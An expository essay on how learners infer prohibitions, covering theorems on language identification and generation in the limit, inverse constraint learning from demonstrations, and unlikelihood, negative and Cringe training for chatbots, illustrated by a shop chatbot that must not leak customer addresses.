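Counting upward through the items works only because each rule book forbids finitely many of them. The shop's rule forbids infinitely many, since a leak can be worded in endless ways, and a learner that counted upward would produce every one of them once. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's main theorem covers such rules too. It gives a single method that generates in the limit for every countable list of rule books that each permit infinitely many items.

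A learner that trusts the first rule book on the list until an example contradicts it, then moves to the next, can get stuck on one that is too permissive. Kleinberg and Mullainathan instead look for rule books they call critical. A rule book is critical if it permits every example seen so far and permits nothing forbidden by any earlier rule book that also permits those examples. Each critical rule book is therefore at least as strict as the critical ones before it.

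The true rule book eventually becomes critical permanently, because only finitely many rule books come before it, and each of those that forbids something it permits is ruled out once the demonstrator shows an item it forbids. From then on, every critical rule book later in the list permits only items that the true one permits. At each step, the learner considers one more rule book, picks the last critical one so far and outputs an unseen item that it permits. That rule book may well be too strict, but the true one still permits the output.

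This safety can greatly reduce the learner's range, because the rule books it follows may become stricter and stricter. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) prove that for most lists of rule books, no learner from a broad class that includes next-token predictors can produce only permitted items and also remain able to produce every unseen permitted item. In the example, whenever the learner stops offering the item that Gold's demonstrator is holding back, the demonstrator shows that item and holds back another, so the learner keeps excluding permitted items. Kalavasis and colleagues also prove that with negative examples, a learner can achieve both goals for every countable list.

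If the shop wants its bot to read back a customer's own delivery details, the bot has to work close to the boundary between permitted and forbidden output, where the theorem about compliant output is much less reassuring.

### Checking another system's output

Suppose the shop buys a chatbot and hires an auditor to find out whether the bot can break the rules. The auditor sees permitted examples and can check whether the bot could produce any particular item. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, analyze this task with true statements as the permitted items and hallucinations as the violations, but their proofs also apply to other kinds of rule. After each example, the auditor declares the bot compliant or not, and succeeds if every verdict from some point on is right.

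They prove that such an auditor exists for exactly those lists of rule books that a learner can identify from permitted examples. In the example, a bot that can produce every item complies with the open rule book and violates all the others. To judge this bot, the auditor must decide whether anything at all is forbidden, and Gold's demonstrator can prevent it from doing so.

In general, an identification method can be turned into an auditor. The auditor takes the method's current guess at the rule book and checks a growing range of items for any that the bot can produce but the guess forbids. Once the guess is right, the auditor will eventually find a violation if there is one.

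The proof of the converse uses an auditor to identify the rule book. For each candidate rule book, the learner runs the auditor on a hypothetical bot that could produce everything the candidate permits. Permitted examples eliminate candidates that forbid too much, and the auditor eliminates those that permit too much. The learner outputs the first candidate that passes both tests. So if identification is impossible for some list, a reliable auditor is impossible too.

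This makes checking harder than complying. A model can learn from permitted examples to produce only permitted items, even when no auditor could reliably judge every bot from the same examples.

Karbasi and colleagues show that auditing becomes possible for every countable list when violations are labelled. The auditor declares the bot compliant until it sees an item that is labelled as forbidden and that the bot can produce, and then declares it non-compliant. Every item eventually arrives with its label, so the auditor will eventually see any violation the bot can produce.

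Karbasi and colleagues see their theorem as theoretical support for training models on human feedback. It supports the point that labels carry information that permitted examples lack, but the auditor in the proof only compares the bot's outputs with a list. It would miss a leak in new wording until somebody labelled that exact wording. A shop that labels a few hundred leaks needs its system to generalize from them, which the theorem doesn't cover. The researchers also leave open how many negative examples are necessary and what happens when some labels are wrong.

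### Pairs with no label

In *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) study a learner that receives pairs of items and knows that exactly one item in each pair is permitted, but not which one. Every permitted item must eventually appear in some pair.

If item 40 is the only forbidden one, every pair must include it. After seeing 40 with 7, the learner can't tell which of the two is forbidden, but it can already output any other item safely. A second pair, such as 40 with 112, lets it identify the rule book. Under the open rule book, which forbids nothing, there are no such pairs, so the first pair shows that something is forbidden. The format therefore avoids the case in which Gold's learner failed.

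Pairs can also make learning less fragile. If the learner knows that exactly one item is forbidden, but a single violation slips into the permitted examples, the demonstrator can show every item, and this sequence fits every rule book equally well. With pairs, the learner can count how many pairs leave out each item. Only mistaken pairs leave out the forbidden one, while the count for any other item keeps growing. In an illustration by Li and colleagues, item 3 is forbidden and one of six pairs is mistaken. Item 3 is missing from one pair, and every other item is missing from at least four. The method tolerates any finite number of mistaken pairs, even if the learner doesn't know how many there are.

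Without labels, however, pairs can fail to distinguish rule books that permitted examples would. If one rule book permits only even-numbered items and another only odd-numbered ones, a single permitted example is enough to identify the right one. But the pairs 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6 are consistent with both, however many such pairs the learner sees. The learner can't even generate safely, because no item is permitted under both. Li and colleagues prove that, with error-free data and excluding rule books that forbid everything or nothing, pairs allow identification for strictly fewer lists of rule books than permitted examples do. Identification from pairs still requires tell-tales. It also requires that, whenever neither of two rule books is stricter than the other, at least one item is permitted by both and none is forbidden by both.

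Most realistic alternatives would fail that last requirement. For example, two privacy policies may disagree about whether a woman's husband can learn her address and whether a courier can, but both will forbid posting it online. Unlabelled pairs could then leave the learner unable to choose between the two policies.

A comparison that marks one item as worse provides more information than these pairs do. In the example, the comparison would amount to a labelled violation if "worse" meant "forbidden", but it often doesn't mean that in preference data.

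### When an absence counts as evidence

Gold's demonstrator can hold back a permitted item for as long as it takes to mislead the learner. Ordinary speakers and customer-service agents don't choose their words that way. If a certain kind of reply were permitted and made up 1 percent of what agents say, it would be missing from 500 independent replies with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.0066. A forbidden reply would certainly be missing, so the absence is about 152 times as likely if the reply is forbidden as if it is permitted and that common.

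This is called indirect negative evidence. The learner infers that something is forbidden because it would have appeared by now if it were allowed. How convincing this inference is depends on what the learner believed beforehand. If the learner starts at even odds, 500 replies in which the thing never appears raise the probability that it is forbidden to 99.3 percent. If the learner starts by assuming that only one in a thousand such replies is forbidden, the same 500 replies raise the probability to about 13 percent.

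The argument also works only for replies that would otherwise be common. A permitted reply that makes up 0.01 percent of the total is missing from 500 draws about 95 percent of the time, so its absence is almost no evidence that it is forbidden. The exact wording of a long reply is nearly always rarer than that, so the learner has to reason about kinds of reply, such as "reads out an address to someone else", and must already be able to sort replies into those kinds.

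Researchers have used this idea to prove positive results since at least Horning's *A Study of Grammatical Inference* (1969), which considered grammars that give each sentence a probability. In *Language Learning from Stochastic Input* (1992), Kapur and Bilardi assume that the learner can compute a lower bound on how often each item would occur if it were permitted. That assumption is enough to solve the example that defeated Gold's learner. The learner suspects item n if it is still missing when the probability of so long an absence, assuming the item is permitted, has fallen to 1 in 2ⁿ. If item 7 would make up 1 percent of draws when permitted, this takes 483 draws. The learner names the lowest-numbered suspect that is still missing, or the open rule book if there are none.

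If nothing is forbidden, the expected number of false suspicions over an endless sequence is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. Each one ends when the suspected item appears. If item 40 is forbidden, the learner eventually suspects it and never has reason to stop. So whichever rule book is right, the learner settles on it with probability one, without seeing a violation.

Random sampling alone doesn't achieve this. Kalavasis and colleagues use a setting Angluin introduced in 1988, where examples are drawn independently from an unknown distribution that gives every permitted item some chance of appearing. Their impossibility result holds there too. If permitted items have no known minimum frequency, item 40 could always be permitted but too rare to have appeared yet.

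The sampling assumption has another part that is easy to overlook: the item must be missing because it is forbidden. Suppose the shop's lawyers replace every address in the transcripts with a blank before training. This removes the addresses that agents properly read back to their owners along with any leaks, so the absence of addresses says nothing about which uses the rule allows. Deleting only the leaks would do no such harm to the inference, since permitted uses would still appear at their usual rate. (Knowing what a demonstrator was trying to achieve can make an absence more informative still.)

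In *'Ideal learning' of natural language*, Chater and Vitányi (2007) study an ideal learner that predicts the next word by combining all computer programs that could have generated the text so far. A program's weight halves with each additional bit of length. Chater and Vitányi assume that some computable process, possibly with random input, generates the text and that the text contains no violations. The probability that the learner gives to forbidden next words, added up over an endless text, then has a finite expected total, so the expected probability at each word must shrink toward zero as the text continues.

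Their proof uses the small penalty described earlier: a model that gives probability ε to forbidden output has a loss of −log(1 − ε) on permitted text. For the ideal learner, the expected total of these losses can't exceed the length in bits of the shortest program for the true source, because that program is part of the mixture from the start. Each unit of probability given to forbidden words adds at least one nat, or 1.44 bits, to the loss. If the shortest program is a million bits long, the expected total probability given to forbidden words over an endless text is therefore at most about 690,000, equivalent to that many certain violations.

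Chater and Vitányi stress that no computer could run their learner exactly and that their result doesn't give the speed of learning. Their measure also weights each context by how often the source produces it, so a learner could keep a high probability of leaking in situations that almost never occur in the text without changing the total much. A determined caller may try to create those situations with a chatbot.

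### From endless data to a finite training run

These theorems don't predict what a neural network will do after ten thousand demonstrations. Karbasi and colleagues argue, correctly for the worst case, that ignoring the limits of computers strengthens their negative result, because no better hardware could overcome it. But the impossibility proofs require the learner to succeed for every rule book on the list and every order of examples, and to be exactly right forever. A network that learned the shop's rule from ordinary transcripts and applied it correctly in all but one call in a million wouldn't contradict them.

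The positive results don't automatically apply to imitation training either. The generator that Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct can check what each candidate rule book permits, and by design it falls back on stricter ones. Imitation training provides no list of candidates, and nothing in the loss makes a network prefer the stricter of two rule books that fit the data equally well. For finite lists, they prove that a fixed number of distinct examples is enough for safe generation from then on. But that number depends on the list, and nobody can write down the list of rule books that a pretrained network treats as possible.

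The numbered items also leave out resemblance. Item 40 is no more like item 41 than like item 1,000,000, so a learner can infer nothing about one violation from a label on another unless the list of rule books connects them. In a real network, shared parameters connect similar texts, so one labelled leak might teach the network to avoid thousands of others.

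## Inferring a constraint from what a demonstrator avoids

Gold's demonstrator has no goal and can show permitted items in any order, so the learner can't conclude anything from the order. Robots usually learn from people with a goal, such as driving across town. If such a person passes up an easier way to reach the goal, that way was probably forbidden.

In inverse constraint learning, a learner infers an unknown rule from demonstrations that all follow it, usually combined with a description of what the demonstrator wanted.

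### Two roads from a depot

Suppose two roads lead from a depot to a customer. The short one costs 4 and the long one costs 7, in units that combine time and fuel. Drivers aren't perfectly efficient, so assume that they choose each road with probability proportional to exp(−cost). If both roads are open, a driver takes the long one with probability

e^−7 / (e^−4 + e^−7) ≈ 0.047.

If the short road is closed, she always takes the long one, so a single long trip is about 21 times as likely as when both roads are open. Three long trips in a row have a probability of about 0.0001 if both roads are open, and are about 9,400 times as likely if the short road is closed. An observer who starts out believing that one road in a thousand is closed should put the probability of a closure at 2 percent after one long trip and 90 percent after three.

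The avoided road's cost matters as much as its absence from the driver's trips. If that road costs 10 instead of 4, she would take the other one about 95 percent of the time even if both were open. Three trips on the other road are then only 1.16 times as likely if the avoided road is closed as if it is open. This is indirect negative evidence, and the cost is used to estimate how often she would take the missing road if it were allowed.

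Similarly, in the shop's transcripts, an agent could end a call within a minute by reading out the address, but she spends five minutes taking a message. Anyone who knows that agents like short calls can guess that a rule stops her from giving out the address.

### Treating cheaper trips as violations

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, developed a version for robots and vehicles. They give their program a model of how the vehicle moves, the start and end of each trip, and a measure to minimize, but no map of the forbidden places. They assume that each demonstration keeps that measure as low as the rule allows.

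For each demonstration, the program generates trips between the same endpoints that better meet the demonstrator's objective. It repeatedly alters a trip in a random direction, by an amount that keeps the trip physically possible and better than the demonstration. Every one of these better trips must cross a forbidden place, because otherwise the demonstrator would have taken it. The program then divides the map into cells and marks each cell 0 for safe or 1 for forbidden. The marks along each demonstration must add up to 0, and the marks along each better trip must add up to at least 1. A cell is certainly forbidden if no map that marks it safe can meet these conditions, and the program checks this for each cell in turn.

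If a path through ten cells that no demonstration visits would score better than the demonstrator's path, we can infer only that at least one of the ten is forbidden. Changing just a short stretch of a demonstration narrows this down, because the new path includes fewer unvisited cells.

Chou and colleagues illustrate the method on a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped forbidden region. Before any demonstrations, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible maps. The table shows how many remain after the demonstrations.

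| Number of demonstrations | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the demonstrations alone | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Also using cheaper trips | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

The four demonstrations leave eight cells unvisited, and alone they fit any combination of those eight being forbidden, including none. Gold's learner had the same difficulty with the open rule book. The better trips that the demonstrator didn't take rule out the map on which nothing is forbidden, even though nobody has demonstrated a violation. The last three maps differ in which of two cells are forbidden, and the method can't decide between them because no task has a better trip through only one of the two.

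Chou and colleagues prove that the method can identify forbidden cells with certainty only in the outer layer of a forbidden region, one step deep. It can establish that a cell is forbidden only if every other cell on the more efficient trip is already known to be safe, so the vehicle has to enter and leave the forbidden region within a step.

The kinds of rules a learner can express make a large difference. In a test on hilly ground, the candidate rules were limits on slope instead of forbidden places, and the program recovered the correct limit from a single trip. A slope limit also applies to hills the robot has never visited, unlike a list of forbidden cells.

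### Choosing the most likely constraint

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) allows for demonstrators who sometimes pass up a better route for no reason. Its algorithm needs a model of the environment without the rule, a reward for every path, and some demonstrations. It assumes that demonstrators choose each path with probability proportional to e raised to the path's reward. The two-road example makes the same assumption if reward is minus cost.

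Forbidding something removes every path that uses it and makes the remaining paths more probable. The algorithm looks for the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable. Since forbidding something doesn't change the rewards of the demonstrated paths, that constraint is the one that removes the largest share of expected trips without removing any demonstrated path. In the example, closing the short road removes 95 percent of expected trips.

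Maximizing this objective alone would mean forbidding everything that no demonstrator did, because each extra prohibition makes the demonstrated paths a little more probable. Scobee and Sastry therefore build a short list of constraints, adding one at a time. Each constraint forbids a single place, action or feature of the environment, and they stop when the next one would improve the fit by less than a chosen threshold.

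They tried this on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor, having already learned the reward from walks across the same floor without the obstacle. The algorithm marked enough of the obstacle's cells as forbidden to make walking through the rest unlikely, but it also marked three cells outside the obstacle. The walks without the obstacle were useful because they showed what people do when nothing is in the way, but the shop has no transcripts from agents who were free to give out addresses.

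### How much the imagined violations contribute

Both methods calculate their negative examples. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) measured how much such examples help. Its learner isn't given a model of how the robot moves, so it first learns one from the demonstrations. It then makes random changes to 24-step stretches of the demonstrator's actions, predicts the results, and keeps the changed stretches that score better than the originals. A neural network learns to rate these as violations and the demonstrations as safe. Another training term is based on the idea that if a demonstrator could gain more by continuing in some direction, a rule must be stopping it.

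Zhang and colleagues checked the results against the true rules, which the learner never saw. Across five simulated robots, 92 to 100 percent of the stretches it kept contained a real violation. They also measured how often each version of the detector rated a random violation as worse than a random safe state, where guessing scores 0.5.

A simple detector trained only on safe states scored between 0.45 and 0.57. Adding the term about optimal behavior, without imagined violations, raised the score to 0.98 on one robot but gave roughly chance results on the other four. With imagined violations alone, the detector averaged 0.78 but classified every movement in the test data as forbidden. The full method scored 0.75 and accepted a much more realistic share of movements. In these experiments, the safe demonstrations mostly helped locate the boundary between allowed and forbidden behavior, and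 the imagined violations showed which side was forbidden.

The resulting controllers still broke the true rule in 3 to 74 of every 1,000 steps, depending on the robot. Their training also used extra runs of mixed quality, which the learned rule filtered. On a four-legged robot with a limit on joint speed, they broke the rule in 15 of every 1,000 steps, compared with 145 for an imitation method called IQ-Learn. But in three of four simple mazes, IQ-Learn broke the rule less often than the new method. Some of that difference arose because IQ-Learn often didn't get far through the maze, reaching the goal from only 5 to 14 of 20 starting points.

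### When the goal is unknown

Inferring that the short road is closed requires knowing what the driver wants. If she values the scenery on the long road at 6, that road's cost to her is only 1. She will then take it 95 percent of the time even when both roads are open, and an observer who doesn't know her taste will wrongly conclude that the short one is closed.

Zhang and colleagues' main method assumes that the learner knows the reward. When they replaced the reward with a network trained to predict its value, violations by the four-legged robot rose from 15 to 89 per 1,000 steps. Training the network to also match how the reward changes with each action reduced violations to 67, but this training requires access to the true reward.

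*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to learn constraints without guessing the demonstrators' goals. Suppose a rule limits the share of time a car may spend close to the one in front. If one safe driver spends 2 percent of the time that close and another spends 4 percent, any mixture of their driving falls between the two, so it is also safe. The learner may pursue a new goal as long as its average behavior, on every measure that could matter, is a mixture of the demonstrators' behavior.

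Lindner and colleagues prove that this is safe and that no larger set of behaviors is guaranteed to be safe. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, object that such a learner only replays earlier behavior and may do very badly on a new task. The objection is fair, but the guarantee still holds. Kalavasis and colleagues found a similar conflict between safety and producing varied output in learners that generate text.

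A newer approach estimates the goals and the rule together. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, simulated walkers who all had to avoid water, although some preferred grass and others rocks. Their algorithm receives the trips without labels showing who made them. It repeatedly sorts the trips into groups, estimates each group's preferences, and adds forbidden tiles that make the whole set of trips more probable. On a small grid, the mean squared error of the inferred rule was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods. Separating the groups seems to explain little of this advantage, because in another test the same algorithm's error was 0.027 with one set of preferences and 0.023 with two.

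### Idle rules, habits and rival explanations

A demonstrator's behavior reveals nothing about a rule she would have followed anyway. In one of Scobee and Sastry's tests, simulated agents crossed a grid from left to right under several constraints, one of which banned diagonal moves up and to the left. The algorithm missed that ban even with 100 demonstrations, because the agents would rarely have made such a move even if it were allowed. The shop's agents are also forbidden to post addresses on social media, but they have no reason to do so during a call, so the transcripts contain no evidence of that part of the rule.

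More demonstrations of the same kind don't help with this. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) describes an algorithm that tracks which constraints are still plausible and generates the demonstrations that would be most informative about them. For the shop, that could mean recording calls in which somebody keeps pressing for an address.

Habits cause the opposite error. Three trips count as three pieces of evidence only if the driver makes a fresh choice each time. If she chose the long road once and has taken it ever since, the probability of her behavior with both roads open is 0.047, not 0.0001. Shop agents may also end every call, out of habit, by asking whether they can help with anything else. Skipping the question would save time, so a learner might infer that the rules forbid skipping it.

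Shah and colleagues found that their algorithm marked dry tiles as forbidden because neither group of walkers had visited them. They also warn that if the threshold for adding a constraint is too low, the algorithm will treat tiles that people merely disliked as forbidden.

Kim and colleagues reduce such errors by combining demonstrations of different tasks. A person making toast never opens the dishwasher, so a learner that sees only toast-making might conclude that opening it is forbidden. Watching someone clean up corrects this, and because neither person breaks plates, the learner can still infer that breaking them is forbidden. Their proof that the learner recovers the exact rule requires as many distinct experts as there are combinations of situation and action, and the rule must prevent each expert from doing something more rewarding. For a grid with 25 cells and eight possible moves,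 that is 200 experts.

Sometimes different explanations predict exactly the same behavior. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an example with two actions, in which a rule limits the second action to three-quarters of the time. A demonstrator who chooses that action exactly that often may like it a little or a great deal, since either way the rule prevents them from choosing it more.

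Explaining the demonstrator's behavior without the rule is worse. An unrestricted demonstrator who always picks the better action would mix two actions only if they were equally good. A learner that accepts this explanation could use the second action all the time, which breaks the rule. Lindner and colleagues prove that in some environments, every explanation based on rewards alone allows violations of this kind.

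Assumptions about the form of the rule can break some of these ties. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) reports that two demonstrations were enough to learn where a robot arm must not push a block, assuming the forbidden area was a box. The paper calls the problem "very ill-posed" without such an assumption.

### Adding demonstrations labelled as bad

A learner given examples of violations no longer needs to know the demonstrator's goal. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) trains controllers on recorded runs, some of which are labelled "non-preferred". The data contains no rewards and no labels on individual steps. The method learns to estimate how likely a piece of behavior is to be non-preferred, then trains the controller to do its task while keeping that estimate low. *SafeMIL* (2025) needs only a few labelled bad runs, plus many unlabelled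 runs, both good and bad. *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do* (2025) trains the controller to match expert runs and avoid undesirable ones.

Labeling a whole run as bad doesn't show which step was wrong. If a car runs a red light halfway through an otherwise normal trip, the learner has to compare many runs to find out what the bad ones have in common. The more efficient trips in Chou and colleagues' work are ambiguous in the same way.

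Labels can teach rules that the demonstrator had nothing to gain by breaking, including the ban on diagonal moves that Scobee and Sastry's algorithm missed. But they cover only the violations someone thought to include, whereas a learner that knows the goal can generate others itself. Burnwal and colleagues say that collecting bad runs is often feasible, while Zhang and colleagues warn that it can be difficult or unsafe. The danger matters less for text, since the shop can write transcripts in which an agent leaks an invented address.

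### Why imitating text doesn't involve this inference

Suppose a model trains by imitation on the three trips along the long road. The loss doesn't include road costs, so it is the same whether the other road costs 4 or 10. The trained model will take the long road from the depot, but it may take the closed road if it starts somewhere else, because its training didn't specifically discourage that. A learner that has inferred the closure can plan around it from any starting point.

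The same is true of the shop's transcripts. When an agent says "I can pass on a message", the loss doesn't depend on what she wanted or how much easier another reply would have been for her. A polite refusal therefore produces the same training signal whether the agent was obeying a rule or didn't have the address.

Copying without inferring the rule also leaves little room for error. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (2025) notes that developers often neglect the safety constraint because they assume the imitation will be accurate enough. Any deviation toward the unsafe side can then cause a violation. Demonstrations that come closest to a limit reveal the most about it, but they are also the most dangerous to copy inaccurately.

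A pretrained language model might make the inference anyway. Its training text is full of people pursuing goals, and knowing what a speaker wants helps to predict her next words. The model could therefore come to represent the agent as someone who is holding back an easy answer. But the imitation loss rewards this only if it improves predictions of the transcripts, and it doesn't distinguish between a model that attributes the refusal to a rule and one that attributes it to habit. (An agent who gave her reason for refusing would make the distinction easier to learn.)

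Developers could try to build this inference into training by scoring replies on how quickly they satisfy the caller, generating alternatives to each agent's reply, and treating any that score higher as forbidden. This would catch many replies that leak addresses, but it assumes that the agents gave the best replies the rules allowed. If they often forgot to mention a discount, the bot would learn that mentioning discounts is forbidden.

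## Penalising named bad outputs with unlikelihood training

A developer who already knows what a bad reply looks like can train the model to make it less likely, rather than inferring what is bad from what agents avoid. *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2019) proposes a simple loss for this, −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives a named bad token. The loss is about 0.02 nats when p is 0.02 and 2.3 nats when p is 0.9. Welleck and colleagues multiply this unlikelihood loss by a weight, α, and add it to the imitation loss for the token that should come next.

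### How hard the loss pushes

In the shop example, the model gives the demonstrated refusal A a probability of 0.90, the harmless alternative B 0.08 and the leak F 0.02. Imitating A lowers the logits of both B and F, but the developer can use the unlikelihood loss to penalize only F.

The slope of −log(1 − p_F) is p_F with respect to F's logit and −p_F × p_j/(1 − p_F) with respect to the logit of any other reply j. A step of size 1 lowers F's logit by 0.02 and raises A's by about 0.018 and B's by about 0.002. Imitating A already lowered F's logit by 0.02, so adding the new term with α = 1 only doubles the decrease. *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing* (2026) gives the general rule that the absolute changes to all the logits add up to twice the probability of the penalized tokens.

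The table shows F's probability after one step, first for this model and then for one that usually leaks, with A at 0.08, B at 0.02 and F at 0.90.

| F before | After imitating A | After penalizing F | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0180 | 0.0193 | 0.0174 |
| 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.25 |

The penalty acts strongly only where the model already favors the bad reply. To lower F's logit by 1 when its probability is 0.02, the developer would have to set α to 50, which would lower the logit by 45 when the probability is 0.90.

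The choice of negative examples is therefore decisive. If a shop listed hundreds of serious leaks that its bot would almost never produce, the loss would hardly change the model. Useful negatives pair a bad output with a situation in which the model is likely to produce it.

### Repetition, the original target

Welleck and colleagues wanted to stop models from repeating themselves. A model trained by imitation often falls into a loop under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. One of their models continued a list of languages by writing "Portuguese" over and over. The unlikelihood loss suits this fault well because a model caught in a loop gives the bad token a high probability.

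The negatives were chosen in two ways. At token level, the model reads human-written text, and at each position every earlier token counts as bad unless it is the correct next one. This needs no labeling, but many of the penalized words would be good continuations. At sequence level, the model reads the first 50 tokens of a passage and writes the next 100, and the loss penalizes the tokens that are part of a repeated phrase. This is on-policy training, meaning the outputs are sampled from the model being trained, so the negatives are mistakes it actually makes.

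The next table shows the share of four-word sequences that were repeats when the models continued Wikipedia articles. Beam search keeps several partial continuations and looks for the most probable one overall. Perplexity is e raised to the average imitation loss per token, so lower is better.

| Training | Repeats, greedy | Repeats, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
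| Token-level penalty | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level penalty | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Both penalties | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | – |

Training with the sequence-level penalty took only 1,500 updates, half of which used the ordinary imitation loss. Repetition fell sharply while perplexity hardly changed, so the imitation loss was again a poor guide to a fault in the output. Human raters preferred text from the model trained with both penalties to text from the imitation-only model in 41 of 50 comparisons.

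Training on more good text reduced repetition much less than the penalty did. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, repeated 50.6 percent of its four-word sequences under greedy decoding. Further imitation training on Wikipedia reduced this to 46.0 percent, while fine-tuning with the sequence-level penalty reduced it to 4.2 percent. Perplexity was worse with the penalty, at 18.49 compared with 15.82 after imitation alone.

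Welleck and colleagues also tried penalizing a random tenth of the words the model wrote. Repetition under greedy decoding on their validation texts fell from 42.9 to 25.3 percent, compared with 13.0 percent when they penalized the repeated phrases. Random penalties probably helped because the model's text was so repetitive that many of the chosen words were part of a repeat. When they penalized a random 90 percent of the words, repetition was 43.4 percent, about the same as without the penalty, and the number of different words the model used fell by half.

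### Copying, overused words and contradictions

*Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to chatbots and gave each bad token its own weight. To discourage overused words, the weight depended on how much more often the model used a word than people did. The most common words made up 49 percent of the model's output and 40 percent of human text. Closing that gap required setting α to 1,000, which raised perplexity from 11.4 to 14.4.

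The experiment on contradictions comes closer to teaching a prohibition, because no single word makes a sentence contradictory. It used pairs of sentences that people had labelled as agreeing, neutral or contradictory. The model imitated the agreeing and neutral pairs, and the loss penalised every token in the second sentence of a contradictory pair.

Before this training, the chatbot rated contradictions as more likely than neutral remarks, with perplexities of 12.5 and 36.7. Contradictions often reuse most of the words in the sentence they contradict, so a model trained by imitation rates them highly. When the chatbot was given one neutral and one contradictory sentence, the neutral one had the lower perplexity only 18 percent of the time. After training, this rose to 78 percent, and the perplexity of contradictions rose to 248.9. Perplexity on ordinary conversation rose only from 11.4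 to 11.9.

The model learned to take context into account, rather than to avoid certain sentences everywhere. Unlikelihood training raised the perplexity of "I love running" from 25.5 to 226.9 when the speaker had said she doesn't like running, but lowered it from 26.2 to 3.1 when she had said she does. The shop's bot would have to draw a similar distinction between callers.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bad sentence pairs, because the new model had also imitated the good ones, which the original hadn't. The improvement was also smaller in full conversations, where the perplexity of contradictions rose only from 35.9 to 63.5 and the model ranked the neutral sentence higher 70 percent of the time, up from 37 percent.

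### Training against malicious replies

*Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation* (He and Glass, 2019) trains chatbots not to insult people by minimizing log p for the bad reply instead of −log(1 − p). The slope for F's logit is then 1 − p_F, so one step at probability 0.02 lowers the logit by 0.98 and F's probability to about 0.003.

This penalty is strongest when the bad reply is already rare, and it never fades, because log p has no lower limit. He and Glass therefore penalize a reply only while it counts as a "hit". They start with 500 malicious sentences, such as "you are stupid". For each one, a search program looks for an input that makes the chatbot likely to say it. The sentence is a hit if the model, given that input, assigns its words about the same probability as those of genuine replies. Training lowers the probability of the hits and also has the model imitate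 ordinary conversation, so that it keeps its other abilities.

On conversations from a technical support forum, the hit rate for the listed sentences fell from 16.4 percent to zero. For 500 other malicious sentences not on the training list, it fell from 12.6 to 2 percent, or to zero when He and Glass added 2,000 automatically generated paraphrases to the list. On telephone conversations, the hit rate for unlisted sentences fell from 27.6 to 13.4 percent without paraphrases and to 2.6 percent with them.

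So labels on some violations can teach a network to avoid others, which the theorems about numbered items couldn't show. But the unlisted sentences, such as "You are so stupid", were often close variants of the listed ones. The experiment shows that the penalty carries over to new wordings of an insult, but it is weaker evidence that the penalty carries over to new kinds of insult.

### The Cringe loss

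When the developer labels a reply as bad, the model still has to find something else to say. The Cringe loss of Adolphs and colleagues addresses this by contrasting each bad token with an alternative. The program takes the model's most probable next tokens, excluding the bad one, and draws one of them at random according to their probabilities. If s⁻ is the logit of the bad token and s⁺ that of the alternative, the loss is

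log(1 + e^(s⁻ − s⁺)).

Training lowers s⁻ and raises s⁺ by the same amount, while the model continues to imitate good examples as usual. In the shop example, the program would draw A about 92 percent of the time, and when it did, F's logit would fall by 0.022. The Cringe loss is usually about as weak against a rare leak as the unlikelihood loss.

Adolphs and colleagues then train a classifier on the original good and bad examples, have the chatbot reply to the training prompts, and use the classifier to label the replies. They add the labelled replies to the training set and train the chatbot for another round.

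They tested the method on three tasks. In the first, chatbots had to reply safely to toxic comments, and in the second, they had to avoid contradicting themselves. The third used about 22,000 open-ended conversations in which people had marked each chatbot reply as good or bad. It is scored with F1, which measures how many words the model's replies share with good human replies.

| Model | Safe replies | Replies without contradictions | F1 in open conversation |
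|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.4% | 79.3% | 14.9 |
| Unlikelihood | 86.7% | 92.3% | 17.5 |
| Cringe, one round | 94.5% | 95.3% | 17.8 |
| Cringe, repeated | 99.9% | 96.5% | 17.8 |

The starting model had learned only by imitating general data, not the good examples from these tasks, so its scores don't show how well imitating those examples alone would have worked. The comparison between the two penalties is fairer. The Cringe loss has a clear advantage on safety but a very small one in open conversation. On topics that didn't appear in training, the repeated version scored 17.8, below unlikelihood's 18.5.

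The 99.9 percent score should also be read with caution, because the classifier that graded the final replies had labelled the model's replies during training. But a separate toxicity detector also gave the model 99.9 percent, compared with 77.2 percent for the starting model. Some of the safe replies are odd. The model answered one obscene comment by expressing sympathy, asking whether the writer had any pets and mentioning its own cat. Its F1 on ordinary conversation didn't fall, so it wasn't deflecting everything this way, but the safety score doesn't measure whether it recognized what was wrong with the comment.

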